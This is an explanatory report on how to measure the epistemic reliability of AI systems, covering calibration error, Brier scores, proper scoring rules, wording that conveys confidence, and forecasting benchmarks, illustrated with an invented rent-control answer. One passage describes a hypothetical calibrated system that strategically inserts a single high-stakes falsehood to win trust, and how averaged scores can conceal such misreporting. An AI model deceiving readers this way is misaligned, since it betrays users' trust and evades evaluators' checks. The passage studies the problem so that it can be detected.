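# Measuring the epistemic reliability of AI systems: calibration, false certainty, stakeholder omission and the preservation of contested claims

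## What these measures are meant to detect

The epistemic reliability of an AI system is the degree to which people can form well-founded beliefs from what it writes. Its most familiar component is accuracy, the share of the system's statements that are true. Readers also infer from an answer how sure to be, whether informed people disagree, and who stands to gain or lose. A chatbot built on a large language model (a program that generates text from patterns learned from a large body of writing) can mislead readers about all three without writing a false sentence.

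Calibration compares the probability a system gives to a claim being true with how often claims given that probability turn out to be true. The false certainty rate is how often a system states as certain a claim that is false or unjustified. Contested-claim preservation is the share of real disagreements that an output still presents as disagreements. Stakeholder omission is the share of relevant people or positions that an output leaves out.

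### One answer, four failures

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant, "Does rent control help tenants?" Rent control is a legal limit on rents or on how fast they may rise. The assistant replies:

> (1) Rent control lowers rents in the homes it covers. (2) If your city adopts a cap this year, there is a 90% chance that its rents will rise more slowly next year than this year. (3) San Francisco's 1994 expansion of rent control raised rents across the city by 5%. (4) Catalonia's 2020 rent cap shrank the supply of rental homes. (5) Under rent control, existing tenants are more likely to stay in their homes, and developers build less. (6) Keeping people in their homes matters more than an efficient housing market.

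The answer is invented, but the research behind it is real, and sentence 1 summarizes that research fairly. In *Rent Control*, Kholodilin (2024) counted 65 studies of rents in controlled homes. Of these, 56 found that control lowered rents, 6 found no effect and 3 found an increase. Counting studies is a crude method because it gives weak and strong studies equal weight. Still, the publisher was a free-market think tank with little reason to make rent control look good, and the results are lopsided enough to justify a flat claim (one with no hedge or attribution).

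A single outcome can't show that the probability in Sentence 2 was wrong. If rents speed up, that may have been the one case in ten. But suppose the assistant has made the same forecast for 50 cities, at 90% each time, and rents slowed in 35 of them. The assistant is then poorly calibrated, because its forecasts were right only 70% of the time. Readers who relied on them faced a 30% risk of error, three times the 10% that the forecasts implied.

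Sentence 3 is worded with too much certainty. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, compared small apartment buildings from before 1980, which the 1994 law covered, with similar but uncovered buildings from the 1980s. The comparison gives a fairly direct measure of what happened in the covered buildings, where landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15%. It doesn't directly measure the effect on rents across the city, because both sets of buildings are in the same market and researchers can't observe San Francisco without the law. They have to infer the citywide effect from the lost supply. The working-paper version by Diamond and colleagues estimates this effect at 5.1%, while the abstract of the March 2019 version states only that the loss "likely drove up market rents". The assistant's sentence omits the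 "likely". Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported material into polished text that no longer shows its uncertainty.

A "probably" would mend sentence 3. It would not mend sentence 4, because there two research teams disagree. Monras and Montalvo (2023), in *The Effect of Second-Generation Rent Controls*, found that expensive homes left the Catalan rental market and that no matching number of cheaper ones entered it. Jofre Monseny, Martínez Mazza and Segú (2023), in *Effectiveness and supply effects of high-coverage rent control policies*, studied the same policy, found average rents 4% to 6% lower, and saw no evidence of a smaller supply. The two teams even drew on the same register of rental contracts, as Pérez García (2026), in *Effectiveness of Rent Controls*, points out. The assistant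 has picked one team's result and reported the matter as closed. (Kasneci and Kasneci want systems to surface conflicting sources instead of silently reconciling them.)

Sentence 5 mentions sitting tenants and developers but omits newcomers still looking for a home, for whom the answer may well be the opposite. Diamond and colleagues describe the San Francisco law as a transfer from the city's future renters to those who lived there in 1994. The same split appears in the Clark Center's *Housing in New York*, a poll of leading economists on a proposed four-year freeze of the city's stabilised rents. Of the 41 who answered, 32 disagreed that the freeze would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing, 3 agreed and 6 were uncertain. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley, who was uncertain, explained that sitting tenants would find their homes more affordable while anyone seeking an apartment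 would probably find fewer.

The answer also omits small landlords, which is odd because the 1994 vote it cites in sentence 3 ended an exemption for them. San Francisco's original 1979 law exempted owner-occupied buildings of up to four units, on the ground that "mom and pop" owners were less driven by profit than large companies. Supporters of the 1994 change argued that larger businesses had since bought most of the small buildings, so how many small landlords it affected is open to argument, but a reader of the answer would not learn that the law had ever treated them differently.

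A grader who scores the same answer for accuracy looks for a published source behind each factual claim. The grader finds one for sentence 1, sentence 3 (the working paper has the figure), sentence 4 (Monras and Montalvo) and both halves of sentence 5. The forecast can't be scored because its outcome isn't known yet, and the value judgement can't be scored because no source could show it to be true or false. All five remaining claims are correct, so the answer scores 100%, even though those claims include the unwarranted flat claim and the buried dispute. The missing groups don't affect the score, because accuracy is measured only over claims in the text. Deleting sentence 5 would also leave the score at 100%. Assessing the calibration of the 90% in sentence 2 requires both the stated confidence and a record of which claims were correct, and an accuracy score uses only the record.

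Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, distinguish a system's accuracy from how well it conveys its certainty. An accurate system can overstate its certainty about correct outputs, while a system that fabricates material can still behave well in this respect by flagging that material as unverified.

### Claims, references and judges

Most of these measures count claims, so an evaluator first has to split the output into individual claims. A claim is a statement that can be right or wrong, or warranted or unwarranted, on its own. The rent-control answer has six sentences and seven claims.

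| Claim | Kind | A possible reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controlled rents fall | Well-supported finding | Reviews of the research |
| 2. 90% chance that rents slow next year | Forecast with a probability | Next year's rents, over many cities |
| 3. San Francisco's expansion raised city rents by 5% | Uncertain estimate | The study, with its stated limits |
| 4. Catalonia's cap shrank supply | Disputed causal claim | The rival studies |
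| 5a. Sitting tenants are more likely to stay | Finding | Studies of tenants' moves |
| 5b. Developers build less | Finding with thinner support | Reviews of the research |
| 6. Staying put matters more than efficiency | Value judgement | Surveys of what people hold |

How an evaluator splits a text into claims affects the scores. One evaluator may treat claim 3 as a single unit, while another may divide it into "the expansion raised rents" and "the rise was 5%" and fault only the second. The same flaw then affects one claim in seven (14%) for the first evaluator and one in eight (12.5%) for the second. Each claim must also make sense alone, so "developers build less" has to keep the words "under rent control". Hedges and attributions must stay with the claim too. Shortening "there is a 90% chance that rents will slow" to "rents will slow", as one might for ordinary fact-checking, removes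 the stated confidence that the evaluator needs to measure.

Readers also infer claims that the text doesn't state. The assistant never says that rent control helps tenants as a whole, but a person who asked that question and got this reply would probably conclude that it does. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count such implied claims, and this decision matters most for omissions.

The table's last column lists references, which are whatever the evaluator scores the output against. Even this short answer needs several kinds: outcomes for the forecast, research reviews for the findings, and both Catalan papers for the dispute. For claim 6, a survey can establish who holds the view and how many do, but not whether it is right.

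Splitting and scoring thousands of answers by hand is slow, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The judge receives a claim, the reference and usually a rubric, and returns a label or a score. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics as criteria for assessing the quality of a model's output. Without a reference, the judge can rely only on what it learned in training, and if it learned the same one-sided account of Catalonia as the assistant, it will not flag sentence 4.

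### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of disagreement

Statisticians call uncertainty that more evidence would reduce epistemic uncertainty. For example, fuller records would resolve much of the uncertainty in Pérez García's own study of a second Catalan rent cap, which began in 2024. In his main estimate, rent growth in the capped municipalities was about 3 percentage points lower than elsewhere, and new tenancy agreements fell by around 13%. But he had rent data for only 173 of the 680 municipalities in his comparison group, and the data gave average rents without the size of the homes. Rents in the two groups had also followed different trends before the cap. When he used methods meant to correct for that, the effect on rents largely disappeared, but the fall in agreements remained.

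Other uncertainty would survive any amount of study. Next year's rents in one city depend on interest rates, on migration, on whether a large employer happens to leave, and a perfect archive of every past rent cap would still leave them open. The usual name for this is aleatory uncertainty. (Where the line falls depends on what evidence one regards as obtainable, so the distinction is softer than the two names suggest.)

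Calibration does not distinguish epistemic doubt, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatory doubt, which comes from chance. If an assistant says 60%, and such claims come true 60% of the time, it is calibrated, whether the remaining doubt reflects chance or a failure to read the available studies. The difference matters to the reader because epistemic doubt is a reason to look further or wait for the next study, while aleatory doubt is a reason to plan for both outcomes.

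Disagreements can be divided in a similar way. The two Catalan teams disagree about a fact, whether the supply of rental homes shrank, and better data could change one side's mind. The dispute over Claim 6 is about values. Two people could accept every number from San Francisco and still disagree about whether keeping a long-standing tenant in place is worth more than a vacancy for someone new. Kholodilin makes this distinction in his review. Rent control may raise home ownership or lower inequality, but he writes that whether either counts as a benefit is a matter of political value judgement, not economics.

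Some findings that seem to conflict can both be true. San Francisco lost rental homes, while one team found that Catalonia did not. The IEB's *New Light on the Effects of Rent Control in Catalonia* (2023), a brief from an economics institute in Barcelona, attributes such differences to how easily landlords can move homes out of the regulated market. San Francisco's landlords did so by converting apartments into condominiums. This explanation comes from the team that found no loss of supply, which has an interest in it. It would reconcile the San Francisco and Catalan results, but not the conflicting results of the two Catalan papers, which concern the same policy in the same place.

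The label "contested" should therefore apply to individual claims, not whole topics. Rent control is politically controversial, but claim 1 has broad support, and the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* treats a proposed 5% cap on rent increases by corporate landlords as a question on which economists have mostly made up their minds. An assistant that said "experts disagree" with every sentence about rent control would misreport the field about as badly as one that never said it.

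### Where the demand comes from

In December 2025 Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, proposed a public set of "epistemic virtue evals" (evals are standardised tests of AI systems), with leaderboards simple enough for journalists to use. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) lists six possible tests:

- Creator bias: swap the company, ideology or client in otherwise identical scenarios and see whether the model favours its maker.
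- Sycophancy: make the same kind of swap with the user's apparent views.
- Calibration: grade stated probabilities with proper scoring rules, which reward a speaker for reporting the probability actually held.
- Clarity: penalise hedging that hides a commitment, and reward crisp summaries with traceable citations.
- Thoroughness: look for wide coverage where the user is searching, and for balanced, representative points where the user wants a summary.
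- Precision: extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model, and score each against sources.

Calibration is the only one of the four measures that Forethought lists by name. The list also includes precision, which is close to false certainty, and thoroughness, which is close to stakeholder omission, but Forethought gives no formula for either. Nothing on the list corresponds to contested-claim preservation, though elsewhere Forethought suggests handling controversial ground truth by marking things as controversial or letting users choose which sources to trust. The clarity test is a useful check on the others, because without it a system could avoid being marked down for false certainty by writing "may" in every sentence. Forethought's main argument for building the tests is that developers get the qualities they can measure.

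Government demand came earlier, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. One is ideological neutrality. The other, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". On a plain reading, sentences 3 and 4 of the rent-control answer would both violate that clause. The order applies only to federal procurement.

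Under the order, an agency that ends a contract because the vendor did not comply with the clause charges the vendor the cost of decommissioning. The implementing memo, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), lets agencies ask vendors how a model responds when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to individual interpretation. Agencies can also ask for benchmark scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones, but the memo names no benchmark and sets no passing score. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was applying both principles to its own purchases. Whoever enforces the clause also has to decide which information counts as reliable, which is difficult on contested subjects. The order itself takes a position in a live dispute when it lists "unconscious bias" and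 "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI outputs.

Academic frameworks have the same gap. Marchal and colleagues at Google argue that models' reliability and calibration matter more as people rely on them for knowledge. Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers principles but no validated instrument or scoring rubric.

Of the four measures, only calibration has an agreed definition and standard formulas. The false certainty rate, contested-claim preservation and stakeholder omission are proposals, each with several defensible versions, so anyone who reports a score has to state which version produced it. Claim 5b, for example, is that developers build less, and 11 of the 16 studies of construction in Kholodilin's count support it. Evaluators will disagree about whether that is enough to warrant a flat claim, and the assistant's false certainty rate depends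 on their answer. It also depends on whether the denominator is all seven claims or only the flat ones. For sentence 4, one version of contested-claim preservation might accept a bare "studies disagree", while a stricter one would require both findings and some indication of how well supported each one is. An evaluator of omissions has to decide whether "tenants", in an answer about people who already have a lease, includes people still looking for one.

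## Calibration of stated probabilities

A system is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true, about 20% of those it gives 20% are true, and so on. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, not of a single claim, which is why it took fifty cities to fault the assistant's 90% forecast about rents. It is also separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong.

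### Calibration error and the Brier score

For each claim, the two most common scores use a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

For expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts the claims into bins by confidence, usually ten bins that each span ten percentage points. Each bin has an average confidence and a share of claims that are true. The ECE is the average gap between those figures, with fuller bins counting for more:

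ECE = sum over bins of (claims in the bin ÷ all claims) × |average confidence − share true|

The fifty rent forecasts all fall into one bin, with a confidence of 0.90, and 70% of them were true, so their ECE is 0.20. Because ECE uses the absolute value of the gap, it doesn't show whether the forecasts were overconfident or underconfident. Evaluators who want to show the direction also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when a system is overconfident.

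The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to check weather forecasts, needs no bins:

Brier score = average of (confidence − verdict)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a system that always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a system that is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose three systems assess the same 20 claims, of which 13 are true.

| System | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score |
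|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on ten claims (7 true), 60% on ten (6 true) | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| B | 65% on all twenty (13 true) | 0 | 0.2275 |
| C | 90% on ten claims (9 true), 40% on ten (4 true) | 0 | 0.165 |

A's ECE is 0.10, all of it from the 90% group, which has a gap of 0.20 and a weight of one half. For the Brier score, the seven true claims in the 90% group contribute squared errors of 0.01 each and the three false ones 0.81 each, for a total of 2.50. In the 60% group, the six true claims contribute 0.16 each and the four false ones 0.36 each, for a total of 2.40. Dividing the combined 4.90 by 20 claims gives a Brier score of 0.245.

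B and C both have an ECE of 0, but the Brier score distinguishes them. A reader of C knows which ten claims are fairly safe and which ten need checking, while a reader of B learns only that about a third of all the claims are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same criticism of ECE, noting that a system can push it toward zero by stating its overall accuracy every time.

### What the Brier score is made of

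Splitting the Brier score into parts shows why. Take a group of claims that all have the confidence *p*, and call the share of them that is true *f*. Their average squared error is

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The term (*p* − *f*)² is the squared gap between confidence and frequency. The other term, *f*(1 − *f*), would remain even if the gap were zero. It is largest when half the group is true and vanishes when the group is all true or all false, so a system lowers it by sorting true claims away from false ones. Averaged over all groups, that remainder equals *o*(1 − *o*), where *o* is the share true among all the claims, minus the spread of the groups' frequencies around *o*. This gives the full split:

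Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the weighted average of (*p* − *f*)². A lower value is better, despite the name, and a calibrated system scores 0. Resolution is the weighted average of (*f* − *o*)², which grows as the system better separates true claims from false ones. Uncertainty is *o*(1 − *o*) and depends only on the proportion of claims that are true.

| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
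|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.245 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| C | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2275 | 0.165 |

All of C's advantage over B is resolution. A has a sliver of resolution too, but its overconfidence costs it eight times as much. (The split is exact when every claim in a group has the same confidence. With bins that mix, say, 81% and 89%, small leftover terms appear.)

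The uncertainty term makes Brier scores from different question sets hard to compare. If 95% of the claims in a set are true, a system that assigns each claim a probability of 95% scores 0.0475 without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. C scores about 0.77, A 0.55 and B 0.50. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it stays the same when a system inflates all its confidences by the same amount, and it can't replace a calibration score.

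### Why the scoring rule must be proper

A scoring rule is proper if a speaker gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. Suppose a system's evidence supports 70% for a claim, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the system reports 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it reports 100%, the expected penalty falls to 0.30. Training on that rule would push a system to report 100% for every likely claim.

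Squaring the distance removes the incentive. For a belief of 70%, the expected Brier penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. More generally, as the algebra above shows, the expected penalty for a belief *q* and a report *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. ECE lacks this property, since System C could discard its information about individual claims, answer 65% to all twenty as B does, and keep its perfect ECE.

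### A calibrated falsehood

A proper scoring rule doesn't address every concern about honesty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that assigns 90% probability to each of ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. The system is calibrated because nine of the ten are true, but it misleads readers slightly about those nine and badly about the tenth, and the choice of the tenth may be strategic. The paper compares this to a person who tells one high-stakes lie but is otherwise scrupulously accurate in order to win trust.

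System C fits the description. Of the ten claims to which it gave a probability of 90%, nine are true and one is false. The twenty verdicts don't show whether C was really 90% sure of each of the ten or could have picked out the false one.

The Brier score is of limited help in detecting when a system misreports what it knows. A system that knows which nine of ten claims are true but assigns 90% to all ten scores 0.09. It could have scored 0 by assigning 100% to the true claims and 0% to the false one, but an evaluator who sees only the 0.09 doesn't know that. Averaging can also hide a misreport. If a system is certain and right about 999 claims and assigns 90% to one it knows is false, its average score is still only about 0.0008.

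*Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, proposes supplementing calibration with a standard against "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A system that gives a plain falsehood a probability of 90% violates this standard even if it is well calibrated on average. The paper also proposes searching for a system's worst statements, since an average dilutes them. However, the standard catches only probabilities that are clearly wrong. A system that gives a probability of 90% wherever the evidence supports 75% may never make a statement bad enough to count as negligent, but a calibration test over a few hundred claims would reveal its overconfidence.

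Neither test establishes what the system knew. Evans and colleagues suggest determining this by comparing the system's output with its purported beliefs, which requires another way to measure its confidence.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Evaluators can measure a language model's confidence in an answer in several ways. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get small products, so evaluators often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and its square root is 0.6. Outside evaluators often can't get these probabilities for commercial models.

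Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 with every question, and explains that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options.

An evaluator can also ask the model the same question twenty times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how many answers agree. If fifteen do, the confidence in that answer is 75%. This method takes twenty runs instead of the one needed for a stated number, and the evaluator has to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing.

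These figures can disagree because they measure different things. Token probabilities partly reflect how an answer is worded. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a question about which lens is thicker at its edges than in the middle. One token-based method gave 0.59 to "concave lens", 0.82 to "concave", and 0.59 to the wrong answer, "convex". A different method gave all three 1.00. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tried to use token probabilities in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and found that written reasoning distorts them further. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token C has a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was weak.

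Agreement among repeated answers measures consistency, so a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it twenty times out of twenty and receive a confidence score of 100%. A stated probability is generated text and changes with the wording of the request, although *Calibration Is Not Enough* finds it steadier in larger models. Models also round their numbers, as people do. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the numbers from ordinary chat models on one test were multiples of five.

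Whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated depends on the model. Among older chat models, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that Claude 1's token probabilities were at least as well calibrated as GPT-3.5's, but its stated confidence was less well calibrated. Claude 2's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models.

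So anyone reporting a calibration result needs to say where the confidence values came from. The stated number matters most for ordinary readers, because they see only the text. They also see hedges such as "probably", but an evaluator has to convert those into numbers before applying any of these formulas.

### How bins and questions move the result

Suppose a system, D, gives 75% to ten claims, of which six are true, and 65% to ten others, of which eight are true. With ten bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, each with a gap of 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. With five bins, both groups fall in the bin from 60% to 80%. Their average confidence is 70% and 14 of the 20 claims are true, so the ECE is 0, even though D was right less often on the claims it was more confident about.

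Narrow bins can make a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated, because each bin holds few claims. A perfectly calibrated system that puts 70% on ten claims will still show an average gap of about 11 points, because the number of true claims varies by chance around seven. Twenty real claims, as in the example above, would be too few to establish that A is worse calibrated than C.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. Michael and colleagues ran a preregistered study of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. For example, the ECE of two of those models varied widely across the sets.

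| Question set | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-o3 |
|---|---|---|
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Reading passages (SAT) | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Logic problems (LSAT) | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Guessing lifespans (LifeEval) | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to be the better calibrated model on the science questions but far the worse on HaluEval. About half the answers supplied in HaluEval were fabricated, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them an average confidence of 96%. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own, which may have contributed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as theirs than in the same answer from a user.

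A calibration study also needs a rule for refusals and unclear answers. Michael and colleagues dropped answers they couldn't parse, along with 54 in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept refusals and scored each one as a random guess at 25%, arguing that leaving them out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

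### How well current models do

Developers publish little about how well their models are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They offer the check as an illustration and not a full survey. The older GPT-4 report did document that training on human feedback had affected the model's calibration, but the reports for later releases left calibration out.

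Outside researchers have filled some of the gap. Across the question sets, Michael and colleagues found that models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. That average hides the hard-easy effect, which psychologists have known in people since the 1970s. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because accuracy falls steeply as questions get harder and confidence falls less. The average therefore depends on the mix of questions, and with enough easy science questions the same models would appear underconfident overall.

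Difficulty is hard to isolate when comparing logic problems with trivia questions, because they differ in many other ways. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. In a typical item, a model guesses the age at death of an American man who has lived at least 25 years, and states the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other items change the sex, the minimum age, or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the real probability for any guess, so the evaluator can compare the model's confidence with that probability instead of a single outcome.

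With a one-year margin, the models' average stated probability was 34%, while the real probability was under 10%. With a twenty-year margin, the average stated probability was 80.5% and the real probability was 92%. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

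Some of that advantage may be memory. The life tables are public, and an automated judge found strong signs of specific table values in 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall pattern survived when Michael and colleagues kept only the responses with no such signs, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which showed almost none, still had an ECE of 0.037. (The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models under test, which isn't ideal.)

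*ConfidenceBench* tests 15 somewhat newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some have deliberately unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
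| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated model because it has the lowest Brier score before rounding. By ECE, GPT-5 is marginally ahead of it, and the human is ahead of both. The human was one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, so the comparison says little about people in general.

Splitting the Brier score into its components shows that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score for different reasons. The outcome being predicted is whether the model's own answer was right, so the uncertainty term depends on the model's accuracy. If Claude Opus 4.6 had stated its overall accuracy of 76% every time, it would have scored about 0.18, much worse than its actual 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored about 0.14 by always stating its accuracy of 83%, so varying its confidence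 improved its score by only about half as much. It tied with Claude Opus 4.6 because it made fewer mistakes.

The same arithmetic weakens one of the paper's main findings, that five models did worse than a random guesser who always says 25%. The guesser scores 0.1875 mainly because it is wrong so often. If each of the five is instead compared with the score it would get by always stating its own overall accuracy as its confidence, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse, and two do better.

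### Forecasts

Measuring calibration requires questions with answers that everyone accepts, which rules out disputes like the Catalan one. Questions about future events eventually get such answers, and these aren't in any training data when the model makes its forecast. ForecastBench, the best-known test of this kind, takes some questions from prediction platforms ("market" questions) and generates others from public databases. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

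*Foresight Arena* (2026) reproduces ForecastBench's early scores, which are now outdated: 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public, and between 0.122 and 0.136 for the best language models. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with a pipeline that searches for current information. A test of whether it was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a shortfall at least this large would occur about 41% of the time. This result is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it, and the institute notes that the margins of error are wide and overlapping.

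The larger weakness is the human side of the comparison. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed record of past human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute that runs ForecastBench concedes that extrapolating from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and has planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

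On market questions, ForecastBench gives systems the current market price, so a system that copied it would look skilled and well calibrated with no judgement of its own. In *The Copier Line* (August 2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than they would have by repeating the price, and that none had reliably beaten it.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested models' forecasts without showing them the market price. Its benchmark, FABench, comes from a company, Raven Labs, and outsiders have had little time to scrutinize it. FABench poses 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026 and lets each model search only material published before that date. On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket contract, six of the eight models with search came close to the market's accuracy or exceeded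 it. Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a squared error only about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always says 50%.

FABench also reports calibration separately. The leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18, but their calibration differed more, with ECEs of 0.058 and 0.110. With 287 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. By that rough estimate, GPT-6 Astra's result is compatible with perfect calibration, while Claude Opus 5.5's ECE is nearly twice what chance would explain.

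## Whether the wording matches the confidence

Calibration scores need a probability for each claim, and most answers contain none. In the rent-control answer, only the forecast in sentence 2 has one. Readers have to judge from the wording how sure to be of the other claims, and "lowers rents", "probably lowers rents" and "may lower rents" convey quite different levels of confidence. To compare the confidence the wording conveys with the system's own confidence, an evaluator has to put both on the same scale.

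### How certain a sentence sounds

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give to a claim being true, judging only from the response. "Rent control lowers rents in the homes it covers" would score close to 1, and "I think it lowers rents, but I'm not sure" perhaps 0.5. Earlier researchers had often recorded only whether a sentence contained a hedge, a method that treats "almost certainly" and "just possibly" alike.

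The direct way to measure decisiveness is to ask people. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) collected 800 texts, including newspaper comments, Reddit debates, scientific writing and arguments by language models. Fourteen coders rated how assertive the texts sounded, and a typical coder's ratings correlated at about 0.7 with the average. The team then trained automatic scorers on these ratings, which had less than half the squared error of earlier scorers. Most later studies instead use an LLM judge whose prompt pairs sample hedges with numbers.

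Readers can still disagree substantially when the correlation is 0.7. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people attach different probabilities to the same phrase depending on the context, the subject and their own expertise, although averages over many people are fairly stable. Suppose a model is 70% confident in a claim and calls it "likely". If half the readers take "likely" to mean 55% and the other half 85%, the average is 70%, so the wording appears to match the model's confidence perfectly even though every reader is off by 15 points.

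Hedges do change what people believe, however. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 native English speakers in the United States. According to UC Irvine (2025), participants saw a language model's answers to sets of 40 exam-style questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They consistently overestimated the model's accuracy when given its ordinary explanations.

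The researchers then opened the answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on the model's internal confidence. Participants' confidence followed these phrases closely, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also trusted longer explanations more, even when these were no more accurate. A scorer that checks only for hedges will therefore miss how length can make an answer sound more certain.

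### The faithfulness score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva compare a claim's decisiveness with the model's confidence in it. For the confidence, they use agreement among 20 repeated answers. The faithfulness of a response is then

F = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Take a response with three sentences and one claim in each:

| Sentence | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
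| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The gaps average 0.27, so F is about 0.73. Sentence 2 accounts for most of the total gap, because it sounds nearly certain although 60% of the model's repeated answers contradict it. Sentence 3 also lowers F, because it sounds more doubtful than the model's confidence warrants. Like ECE, F doesn't show the direction of the error. Decisiveness minus confidence averages +0.13, so the response overstates the model's confidence overall.

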